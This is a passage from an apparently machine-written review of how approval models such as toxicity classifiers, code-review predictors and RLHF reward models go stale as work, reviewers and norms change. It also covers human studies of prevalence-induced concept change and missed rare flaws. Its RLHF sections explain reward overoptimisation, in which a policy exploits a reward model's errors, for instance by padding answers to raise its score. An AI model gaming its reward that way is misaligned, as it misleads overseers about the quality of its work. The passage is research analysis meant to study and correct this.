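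All of these records predate the widespread use of AI to write code. The 2026 studies of code suggestions and citation predictions also tested models on later data, but neither followed an unchanged model through several periods. The citation study found a similar contrast, with one predictor losing accuracy and another holding steady. AI-written code is growing rapidly at Meta, so conditions there are probably closer to those at Qt and OpenStack than to those at the slower projects. Nobody has yet published the same kind of test on AI-written code with approval as the outcome.

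### Old texts under a new toxicity classifier

Content moderation is a natural place to look for norm change, because views of what is offensive differ between cultures and change over time. Many researchers have relied on the Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. Its operators define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They retrain the underlying model from time to time, sometimes without announcing it.

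Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with the service in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Their main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences that researchers split into openings and continuations to test whether language models would continue the openings offensively. In 2020, the service scored 21,744 of the openings above 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity. In February 2023, it scored 11,676 of the same openings above that threshold, a fall of 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

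The texts were identical, so artifact shift cannot explain the fall. Norm change among people may not explain it either, because the classifier changed. Its operators may have used newer human ratings, corrected a known bias, or altered the model in a way that lowered scores for all texts. To find out whether people had become more tolerant, researchers would have to ask a comparable group of people to rate a sample of the 2020 texts again.

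The rescoring shows what happens when a classifier used to filter text changes without notice. A website that blocked everything scoring above 0.5 would have let through nearly half of the openings it used to block, without deciding to relax its rules. If the newer version was closer to current opinion, an unchanged copy of the 2020 classifier would have kept blocking texts that people now accepted.

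Mixing old and new scores also distorts comparisons. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models on many tests, had scored each model for toxicity when it joined, so different models had scores from different versions of the service. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models' outputs in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The new scores produced 24 changes of rank, although the share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models. The share for one OpenAI model, text-curie-001, fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. Even an update that lowered every score equally could change the ranking, because only models scored after the update would get the lower scores.

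The labels on the openings caused a less obvious distortion. Researchers usually report separate results for toxic and non-toxic openings, and many reused the labels from 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated these labels as well as the scores for the continuations, the language models looked more toxic than they had with the old labels, especially after toxic openings. The newer classifier counted only the more toxic half of the old toxic group as toxic, and those openings tended to produce more toxic continuations. An organisation that updates an approval model therefore needs to rescore everything it compares and update the labels it uses to sort artifacts into groups.

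### Changes over generations and centuries

Some changes in approval take longer than any classifier stays in use. *ProgressGym* (2024) tests methods for following changing moral values, using nine centuries of text and 18 language models that represent different historical periods. One test measures whether a method can keep up with values as they change, another measures whether it can predict changes before they happen, and a third covers the feedback loop in which people and AI systems influence each other's values. The project also supplies two kinds of method as a starting point. "Lifelong" methods keep learning as new data arrive, and "extrapolative" methods extend past changes into the future.

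Language models trained on historical texts are an imperfect substitute for the people of the time. The texts come from people who could write and whose work survived, and the range of such people widened over the centuries. A difference between the 15th-century and 19th-century models may therefore reflect a change in values, in who was writing, or in what they wrote about. All three factors in the three-factor formula change from one model to the next. *ProgressGym* can show whether a method can follow the differences between these models, but not whether it can follow the approval of living people.

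Opinion surveys that repeat a question for decades remove part of this difficulty, but the respondents still change as older generations die and younger ones reach adulthood. Comparing answers by year of birth helps to separate this effect from people changing their minds. If people born in the 1950s answer as they did 20 years ago but the overall result has changed, the cause is probably the mix of generations. If their answers have changed too, the shift is closer to norm change.

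This difference affects how well a model could predict answers in a year outside its training data. Changes in the mix of generations are fairly predictable, because researchers can estimate the future size of each age group from today's population. A model that has learned how each generation answers could combine its predictions with those estimates. Changes within a generation are much harder to predict, because doing so requires assuming that a past trend will continue, and a trend can stop or reverse.

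### Different people judging the same items

Asking several groups to judge the same items at the same time separates differences between people from artifact shift and changes over time. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used this method to study how raters' identity affects their ratings. Three pools of raters judged the same 25,500 online comments, with five ratings per comment from each pool. The raters scored toxicity on a four-point scale and also marked insults, profanity and attacks on people's identity.

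Having several ratings from each pool matters because individuals within a pool also disagree. Suppose half the people in each of two pools would call a comment toxic. If five people from each pool rate it, the shares who call it toxic will typically differ by about 30 percentage points by chance. A difference on a single comment is therefore weak evidence that the pools disagree. Averaging over thousands of comments removes most of this noise, provided the ratings come from many different people. If a few raters gave most of a pool's ratings, their personal habits could look like a group difference no matter how many comments they rated.

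*Whose Preferences?* (2024) extended the comparison to trained models. Crowdworkers saw pairs of sentences and were asked how a moderator should treat one compared with the other. Age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity all had a significant effect on the answers, even when the question was what the average American would think. Telling reviewers to apply a common standard may therefore not remove the influence of the reviewer mix, because people also differ in what they believe that standard is.

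The researchers then trained separate models on the answers of different groups and tested them on a control set. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each possible answer, common or rare, differed significantly between groups. Significance alone doesn't show how many decisions would change if a company replaced one group of reviewers with another. A group's model may also have scored lower because the group had different standards from the people who labelled the control set, or because its members were less consistent, which would make their answers harder to learn from.

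Testing every model on every group's answers can help show whether the groups have different standards or one group is just less predictable. Suppose a model trained on younger reviewers agrees with younger reviewers 85% of the time and with older ones 70%, while a model trained on older reviewers shows the reverse. The groups then have different standards, and a change in the reviewer mix would make either model out of date. If both models agree with younger reviewers 85% of the time and with older ones 70%, the older group is probably just less predictable, and changing the training data would not help much.

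The researchers also combined the models by giving each group's model one vote. The combination was more accurate for some narrower groups defined by several characteristics at once. Each group's weight also stays the same when the reviewer mix changes, unless somebody decides to change it. A model trained on pooled verdicts instead gives most weight to whichever group supplied most of them, which may depend on who was available to work that month. But each group's model can still go out of date if standards change within that group.

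### Why archives rarely separate the causes

A company's past records usually contain old reviewers' verdicts on old artifacts, and then new reviewers' verdicts on new artifacts. If approval falls between the two periods, the new reviewers may be stricter or the new artifacts may be worse. You can't tell which from the records, because they contain no verdicts by new reviewers on old artifacts, and collecting more data of the same kind won't fix that.

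The changes also tend to cause one another. A company that starts receiving AI-written code may issue new review guidelines, hire people to apply them and retrain its existing reviewers. Developers then change their submissions to fit the new guidelines. By the time anyone compares the two periods, the reviewers, their instructions and the code have all changed for related reasons.

Comparing organisations has the same weakness. When Islam and colleagues trained PredCR on one project and tested it on another, its AUC ranged from 64% to 81%, depending on the pair. The projects differ in their reviewers, customs and software, so any of these could explain the lower scores.

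### A crossed design

A study can separate the causes by having old and new reviewers each judge both old and new artifacts, which gives four approval rates. The old reviewers are people who gave verdicts in the earlier period and are still available. Their original verdicts on the old artifacts give a fifth rate, which can be compared with their new rate on the same artifacts to show how their own standards have changed. The approval rates below are invented to show the calculation.

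| | Old artifacts | New artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Old reviewers, original verdicts | 72% | – |
| Old reviewers, judging today | 66% | 60% |
| New reviewers, judging today | 58% | 49% |

The records alone would show a fall from 72% to 49%, or 23 points. Of these, 6 points are norm change, because the old reviewers have become stricter about the same artifacts (72% to 66%). Another 8 points arise because new reviewers are stricter than old ones on those artifacts (66% to 58%), and 6 more because the old reviewers find the new artifacts less acceptable than the old ones (66% to 60%). The remaining 3 points arise because new reviewers are 11 points stricter than old ones on the new artifacts, instead of 8.

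Running the unchanged approval model on every artifact in the study would show how much of its staleness comes from changes in the reviewers and how much from changes in the work. If its predictions for new artifacts still match the old reviewers' verdicts but not the new reviewers', the model needs verdicts from the new reviewers. If its predictions match both groups' verdicts on old artifacts but neither group's on new ones, it needs examples of the new work.

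Researchers can test the effect of guidelines by randomly giving half of each group the old instructions and half the new ones. Otherwise, a change in the written rules will look like a change in the reviewers' own standards. It is also best to hide the dates of the artifacts, although reviewers may still recognize old work, for example by its use of an outdated software library. Researchers should specify whether reviewers are to judge such work by today's needs or by those of its time.

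The sample of old artifacts also has to include rejected work in its original proportion. Companies keep the work that was approved, but some of it was approved by luck. If every artifact in a collection had an 80% chance of approval at each review, re-examining only the approved ones would show the approval rate falling from 100% to 80% even with no drift.

This design needs about 570 independent verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point difference between old and new reviewers, and more than 8,000 in each of the four combinations to detect the extra 3 points. Having both groups judge the same artifacts reduces these numbers, because differences between artifacts then cancel out. The old reviewers are also hard to recruit, and those who have stayed may differ from those who left.

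A smaller version of this comparison is possible when the old reviewers have left. Today's reviewers can judge a random sample of old artifacts whose original verdicts are on record. Because the artifacts are the same, any change in the approval rate beyond what noise would produce must come from the reviewers or their instructions. Such a change means the company's approval model needs new verdicts even for familiar kinds of work, though the comparison can't show whether the norms changed or the mix of reviewers did.

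## Training experiments: approval models facing new outputs and new preferences

In a company's archive, the reviewers and the work usually change together, but a training experiment can hold one of them fixed. Researchers can change either a language model's outputs or the judge evaluating them, and then measure how well a reward model predicts the judge's verdicts. In most of these experiments the judge is another computer model, because thousands of human verdicts per run would cost too much.

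### How optimisation makes a reward model stale

Training a policy against a reward model causes artifact shift. The reward model learns from people's choices between outputs of the starting model, a language model fine-tuned on example answers. Its training data therefore cover the kinds of answers the starting model tends to write. Each update to the policy makes high-scoring answers more probable, and after enough updates, the reward model is scoring answers unlike most of its training data.

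Length is a common example. Suppose the first answers run from 50 to 150 words, and people prefer the longer ones because they are more complete. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy may end up writing 500-word answers, which the reward model still scores highly for length but people find padded. The score keeps rising while human approval levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The reward model was accurate on the answers it learned from, but it became stale because training changed the policy's answers, even though people's standards stayed the same.

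Optimisation also makes the errors one-sided. A reward model overrates some unfamiliar answers and underrates others. Training makes the overrated answers more common and the underrated ones rarer, so the average score of the policy's outputs becomes too high even if the reward model had no overall bias to begin with.

The usual protection is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

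training reward = R(x, y) − β · log(π(y given x) / π_start(y given x))

Here R is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_start is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. For an answer of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), a divergence of 200 nats means that the policy typically gives each token about 2.2 times the probability the starting model gave it. A strong penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate but also limits how much the policy can improve.

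Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's outputs may not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model of limited size can't match human judgment everywhere. Training finds the best compromise for the starting model's outputs, which is usually not the best one for a later policy's outputs. Even unlimited old comparisons would therefore give the wrong reward model. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which an "answer" is a point on a plane and the reward model is a very small neural network. Ordinary training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

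### Collecting new preferences in rounds

The early remedy was to collect new human comparisons. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models were unreliable among high-scoring answers, where they had little data. So they trained their assistant in rounds, collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers and then retraining the reward model and the policy. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta also gathered new comparisons of its latest chat models' outputs before further training.

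Neither project was a controlled test of how to use the accumulated data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran one in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a method that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced for studying overoptimisation. Researchers use a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges and train a much smaller one on its labels. They can then score any output with both models, whereas getting human scores for every output would be too expensive.

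The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps, scoring the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds, and the version that used only the latest data with four.

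The penalty was very weak and did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. With β at 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. This makes overoptimisation easy to observe, but developers who use a stronger penalty or stop training earlier would see less of it.

The researchers compared three ways of building each round's training set:

- keeping every comparison from all rounds so far;
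- using only the latest 1,000 comparisons;
- drawing equally from every round while holding the total at 1,000.

After a single round, the policy's gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and became negative. By the fourth round, all three methods kept it positive even at high divergence. Keeping all the data gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the mixed sample did slightly better than the latest data alone. The methods ranked in the same order in the second round.

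By the fourth round, the reward model that kept everything had 4,000 comparisons, while the ones using the mixed sample and the latest data had 1,000 each. The latter two therefore give the fairer test of whether the age of the data matters. They performed about equally well, so an old comparison was about as useful as a new one. Most of the advantage of keeping everything probably came from having four times as much data, which also means that training the reward model takes more compute every round.

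Old comparisons may have stayed useful partly because the policy in these runs restarted from the same fine-tuned model each round. Early in each round, it wrote answers like those in the first round's comparisons, and only later wrote answers like those in the newest ones. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons would have had little data on answers like the early ones.

Restarting mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, using the mixed sample, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had overoptimised early, and its outputs had become too uniform for later training to change much. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and the point where that policy had started worked better, but it did not rescue the runs that had overoptimised most. So a new reward model doesn't necessarily repair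 a policy damaged by a stale one.

Combining old reward models worked less well than combining old data. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their weights, did no better than using the latest reward model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the models' scores or using the lowest one performed nearly as well by the fourth round as keeping all the data.

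The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The average scores from the reward model and the gold model had become similar, but their score distributions still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point. An average can hide errors among the few highest-scoring answers, and training pushes the policy towards those answers.

### Reweighting old comparisons

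New rounds need new verdicts. Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the reward model using only the comparisons it already had. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. For a prompt x with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the weight is

w = [π_now(a given x) · π_now(b given x)] / [π_start(a given x) · π_start(b given x)]

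The weight is large when the current policy is more likely than the starting model to write these two answers. Multiplying each comparison's training loss by its weight makes the average loss over old comparisons equal, in expectation, to the average loss over comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Statisticians have long used this technique, called importance weighting, when their data come from a different population than the one they care about.

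The derivation assumes that preferences stay the same. The full ratio also contains the probability that people prefer a to b in the current period and the same probability for the original period, which cancel only if they are equal. The method can therefore correct for artifact shift but not for norm change. If people have reversed their opinion of a and b, the weight may make the outdated verdict count for more.

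Importance weighting also can't supply information that the old data lack. Suppose step-by-step answers appear in 1% of the original comparisons but would appear in half of those drawn from the current policy. Each original comparison with a step-by-step answer then gets a weight of 50, and each of the others a weight of about 0.5. In a set of 1,000 comparisons, ten would carry half the total weight, and the set would be about as informative as 40 equally weighted comparisons. If the starting model never wrote a step-by-step answer in those 1,000 comparisons, we couldn't learn what people think of such answers by reweighting the data.

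Raw weights are far more extreme for long answers, because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. If the current policy makes every token 10% more likely than before, a pair of 100-token answers has a weight of 1.1^200, or about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights in their language-model experiments by limiting the ratio and then raising it to the power of 0.001.

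They alternated between retraining the reward model with these weights and training the policy against it. Each stage also reset parts of the training procedure and measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the original preferences and judged how often the final outputs beat a reference answer. The corrected results below are for three stages.

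| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably exaggerated, because ordinary reinforcement learning did unusually badly in that run, losing to a simpler method that scored 64.8%. Later stages brought smaller gains, as later rounds did for Wolf and colleagues. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, the win rate was 59.7% with ordinary training and 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% with two, three, four and five stages. Three stages took 19% more computing time than ordinary training and needed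 no new labels.

The reweighting itself probably did not cause much of this improvement. In a single-seed test, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty gave 67.5%, which accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain. The new reference point lets the policy move further from the starting model in total while limiting how far it moves in each stage. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

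The remaining 4.2 points came from a single run, and results in the main experiment had a standard deviation of about two points across seeds. The flattened weights were also nearly equal. With the published settings, no comparison could have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that the current policy was a hundred million times less likely to write would still have a weight of 0.98. The ablation table doesn't include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, so it doesn't show whether the weights made any difference.

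### Adapting to unlabelled outputs

Having people judge a policy's new outputs is much more expensive than generating them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that uses new outputs without having people judge them. It trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from one source and unlabelled text from another, such as comparisons in English and answers in Korean.

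The reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a score from it. A second component, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sources' embeddings (the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other). Training alternates between improving this estimate and adjusting the embeddings to reduce the distance, while the reward model continues to learn from the labelled comparisons. If this succeeds, good answers from the two sources have similar embeddings, and what the model learned about labelled answers also applies to unlabelled ones.

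The method rests on a bound on the reward model's error:

error on new outputs ≤ error on labelled outputs + (K / 2) · W

W is the Wasserstein distance, and K limits how sharply the reward model's score can change between similar inputs. The bound assumes that the same standard determines the right answer for both distributions, so, like importance weighting, it doesn't cover changes in norms.

In the translation tests, a reward model trained only on English comparisons averaged 62.1% accuracy across three languages and three topics, and DIAL raised the average to 66.1%. For legal advice in Korean, DIAL raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, while a model with labelled Korean comparisons reached 69%.

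Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL to keep a reward model up to date while a policy was training. After each pass of policy training, they sampled new answers and adapted the reward model to them, using the original comparisons as the labelled source. The prompts were potentially harmful questions that the policy had to either answer or refuse, so they could measure success objectively without a gold model. Over three random seeds, policies trained with the adapted reward model improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than policies trained with an unchanged one. They didn't test a reward model trained on newly labelled answers, so we don't know how much performance is lost by doing without new labels.

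Making two sets of embeddings alike can also hide real differences. If half of the original answers were good and 90% of the current policy's answers are, the model can match the two distributions only by placing some good new answers near bad old ones. Wu and Choudhury mention a related risk, that the model matches the wrong features. Suppose the labelled task is to pick out the one vegetable among several fruits, and the new task is to pick out the one fruit among several vegetables. The model could match the two sets of embeddings but learn only to avoid fruit, which is the wrong rule for the new task. Similarly, a reward model that overrates padding could place padded new answers near good old ones, because nothing in the unlabelled text shows that people dislike the padded ones.

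### When the preferences themselves change

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, studied the opposite case, in which the outputs stay the same and the preferences change. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the policy itself serves as the approval model. It gives an answer a higher implied score the more it has raised that answer's probability relative to a reference model. For a comparison in which people preferred answer a to answer b, the difference in implied scores is

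h = τ · log(π(a given x) / π_ref(a given x)) − τ · log(π(b given x) / π_ref(b given x))

where τ is a scaling constant. As in training a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula turns this difference into σ(h), the probability that people prefer a, and DPO minimises the average of −log σ(h). NS-DPO adds a weight that depends on the comparison's age:

loss = Σ over comparisons i of γ^(T − t_i − 1) · (−log σ(h_i))

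T is the current period, t_i is the period in which people made comparison i, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The latest comparisons have a weight of 1, those one period older γ, and so on. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The same weights can also be used to train a separate reward model.

At a discount of 0.95, an endless stream of comparisons has a total weight of

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 periods

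The record never has more weight than 20 periods of new comparisons, however long it becomes. A comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 periods. That is about three months if a period is a week and more than a year if it is a month, so a discount is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the period.

### The assumed limit on drift

To derive a guarantee, Son and colleagues assume a limit on the total amount of drift. They consider a simplified policy described by a list of d numbers, with θ_t as the best list for the preferences of period t. The assumption is

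‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

where ‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ is the distance between the best lists for the first two periods. Preferences may change all at once or a little at a time, provided the changes add up to no more than B. The recommended discount is then

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

When there is more drift, old data should be discounted faster. If a drift of B gives a discount factor of 0.95, a drift of 4B over the same number of periods gives 0.90, which halves the total weight from 20 periods to 10.

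With that discount, the loss in reward compared with the best policy for current preferences is at most roughly proportional to d · √B / n^(1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons if B stays the same. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, B grows with n and the bound gets worse. The guarantee is therefore useful for limited or slowing drift. Developers need to know B in advance to apply it, so in practice they would have to estimate B or choose the discount by trial.

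### Tests with changing preferences

In the main language-model test, the researchers took 10,000 pairs of answers, randomly assigned each to one of 100 periods, and labelled them with one reward model before a change point and a different one afterwards. Because the assignment was random, old and new answers were of the same kind and only the preferences changed. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and tested how well its implied scores predicted the second reward model's choices.

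The advantage of NS-DPO grew as the change came later. At a discount of 0.95, the weights explain why. (The "unweighted" column gives the new labels' share of the training data, and all the shares below follow from the formula.)

| First period with new labels | Share of new labels, unweighted | Share of new labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

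When preferences change late in the data, most labels reflect the old preferences, and ordinary DPO learns those. NS-DPO discounts older labels, but it still learns more from the old preferences until the new labels cover about 14 periods.

NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary methods when nearly every pair's label had changed and the change was recent. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, ordinary DPO did about as well. Few organisations would see their reviewers reverse 70% of their choices, so this test supports discounting older data only for drift more extreme than most approval models are likely to face.

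In a second test, a reward model for helpfulness gave way to one for safety, and NS-DPO again did better than ordinary methods, by over 10 points when the change was gradual. In the runs with a sudden change, though, the researchers calculated the discount from the date of the change:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − change point)

With a natural logarithm, this gives about 0.91 for a change at period 50 and 0.77 for one at period 80. A developer with real data would not know when preferences changed, so these runs show what discounting can achieve with a well-chosen rate. The rate may not need to be precise, since accuracy in a small simulation with gradual drift stayed above 80% for every discount from 0.5 to 0.97. Dropping all data older than a fixed number of periods is simpler, but its accuracy was more sensitive to the cutoff.

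A third test used survey answers from different countries. The labels started from American respondents' answer probabilities and shifted gradually to those of German, Japanese or Brazilian respondents. NS-DPO predicted the final country's preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for ordinary methods. Adding the period number to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, did not help much.

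Blending the probabilities of two countries gives the same labels as gradually replacing one country's respondents with the other's. The survey test therefore simulates a change in the reviewer mix as much as a change in reviewers' opinions. If the labels recorded each respondent's country, a developer could keep all the German answers, including the old ones, and discount only the American ones.

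### Keeping or discounting old labels

Wolf and colleagues did best by keeping every old comparison, while Son and colleagues did best by discounting them, but their experiments changed different things. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model never changed, so a label from the first round was still correct in the fourth. The old comparisons covered different answers from the new ones but were still evidence about the same standard. In Son and colleagues' experiment, the answers stayed the same and the standard changed, so many old labels became wrong.

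When the work under review changes (artifact shift), it is better to keep old verdicts and add new ones that cover the new work. Discounting old verdicts by age would discard correct information that the model will need if old kinds of work return. When the mix of reviewers changes, old verdicts still reflect the views of the people who gave them, so it is better to weight them by reviewer group than by age. Of the three sources of drift, only norm change makes the old verdicts themselves misleading.

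Even then, the best treatment depends on how many labels there are. Suppose a company wants to know the current approval rate for one kind of design, and has 100 new verdicts and 900 old ones. If the rate is about 70%, the new verdicts alone give an estimate with a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. Pooling all 1,000 reduces the random error to 1.4 points but adds a bias of 0.9 times the change in standards, so it is more accurate only if standards have changed by less than about five points. With 1,000 new verdicts and the same 900 old ones, pooling is more accurate only if the change is less than about 2.1 points.

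That helps explain why discounting did no harm in Son and colleagues' runs without drift. At a discount of 0.95, their 10,000 comparisons contained about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted ones, which was evidently enough. Wolf and colleagues had 1,000 new comparisons per round, and going from 1,000 to 4,000 clearly improved the results. A company with few labels would lose more by discounting them when preferences hadn't drifted.

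If reviewers become uniformly stricter, their old accept-or-reject decisions become unreliable, but their old choices between pairs of outputs do not. A company could then keep the old comparisons at full weight and use recent accept-or-reject decisions to set the passing score.

Real approval models probably face several kinds of drift at once. A developer could weight each old label by how closely the item resembles current work, then multiply that weight by a discount for age. But none of these experiments changed the outputs and the preferences together, so they don't show how the two weights would interact. Developers could check directly whether the old labels still hold by having current reviewers judge a random sample of the old items again.

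### What simulated judges leave out

A gold model is itself an approval model, so it can go out of date in the same way as the smaller reward model trained on its labels. Wolf and colleagues' gold model was trained on human comparisons of other systems' answers. When a policy's answers move far from those, the gold score becomes an extrapolation. The smaller model may also inherit the gold model's mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake will appear to improve on both scores. Experiments of this kind can therefore underestimate overoptimisation.

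Ackermann and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating an experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, instead of the gold model choosing between summaries. The win rate rose from 57.0% with ordinary training to 70.4% with three stages of their method. The improvement is therefore less likely to have depended on one gold model. But the same language model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so learning its consistent errors would count as success.

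Simulated judges are also more consistent than people. In the main experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, however small the difference. Human reviewers contradict themselves most often when two answers are similar in quality, and most pairs may be similar after several rounds of training, because the policy has stopped writing obviously bad answers. A reward model would then learn less from each new human comparison than from one made by a gold model, and the gains from retraining might shrink sooner than they did in the simulations.

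The simulated preference changes are even cruder. Switching from one reward model to another changes many labels on a known date and for no reason, whereas people's changes of mind usually affect some kinds of work more than others. A new security rule might change verdicts on code that handles passwords but not on other code. Discounting all comparisons at the same rate would then discard too much information about most of the code and keep too much outdated information about the part that changed.

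A gold model also scores the thousandth padded answer the same way as the first, but human reviewers who see every round's outputs might tire of a style they used to like, or come to expect it.

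## Experiments on how exposure to AI outputs changes people's standards

If a gate works well, reviewers see less bad work, and the work they do see is more similar. Psychologists have tested how such changes affect people's judgments, mostly with simple images and short texts. Newer experiments use the outputs and verdicts of AI systems.

### When bad examples become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied what happens to a category when examples of it become rare. In the experiment closest to professional review, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board. They read 240 short proposals for experiments on human volunteers and approved or rejected each one.

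The researchers had asked 361 online raters to score a larger set of proposals from 1 to 7 on whether the experiment should go ahead. They kept the 273 proposals on which raters agreed most. In one ethical proposal (average score above 6), participants would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one (above 4 and up to 6), they would be given a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually make them itch. In an unethical one (4 or below), they would be asked to lick frozen human faeces.

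A third of the first 96 proposals came from each class. The mix then stayed the same for half of the students, while for the other half the share of unethical proposals fell in steps to 4.12%, or about three of the last 72. Students whose mix stayed the same rejected ambiguous proposals about as often in the last 48 trials as in the first 48, but those who saw unethical proposals become rare rejected more of the ambiguous ones at the end. The paper plots this change as curves and gives no percentages, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance (the regression coefficient was 5.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.09 to 7.10). In terms of the three-factor formula, a change in the artifacts caused norm change within a single session.

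Five of the other experiments used dots that ranged from purple to blue. When the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 6%, participants began to call some purplish dots blue, whether the fall was gradual or sudden, and even when the researchers had told them to expect it. In one experiment, the researchers asked two groups to be consistent and offered one of them a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The request alone did not reduce the widening of what participants called blue, while the request and bonus together reduced it but did not remove it. The regression coefficient for the widening was 22 with no request, 28 with the request alone and 15 with both.

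The effect also worked in reverse. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, participants called fewer of the intermediate dots blue.

Other researchers have also found this widening. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract from 2025, reports two experiments that reproduced the colour result. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people counted milder symptoms as mental illness when clear symptoms became less common, although the effects were small. But Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies of body size in which the widening appeared in judgments of women but not of men. They add that it is unclear whether the change lasts once the mix returns to normal.

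Widening a category is sometimes sensible. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who accepts speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, and contrast it with a police officer who starts treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime declines. Changes in what people approve of can also be sensible or mistaken. A company choosing which designs to build may reasonably reject more of them as the average improves, but whether a program leaks passwords doesn't depend on how many other programs do.

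### Rare flaws that reviewers miss

Research on visual search found what looks like the opposite effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people looking for something rare, such as a knife in luggage or a tumour in a scan, often miss it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

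This happens partly because searchers demand more evidence before they report a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, distinguished between how well people tell targets from other items (sensitivity) and how readily they report a target (the decision criterion). When targets were rare, the criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards "no target" (interval 1.46 to 2.14), but sensitivity did not change reliably.

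The true shift is probably smaller than reported. Larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts, which is a common sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Professionals are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a single session. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work, where cancer is rare, than in the session, where half of the cases had it.

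Very rare flaws may be the hardest to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A filter that blocks nearly all dangerous work would make the dangerous work that gets through as rare as the targets players usually missed.

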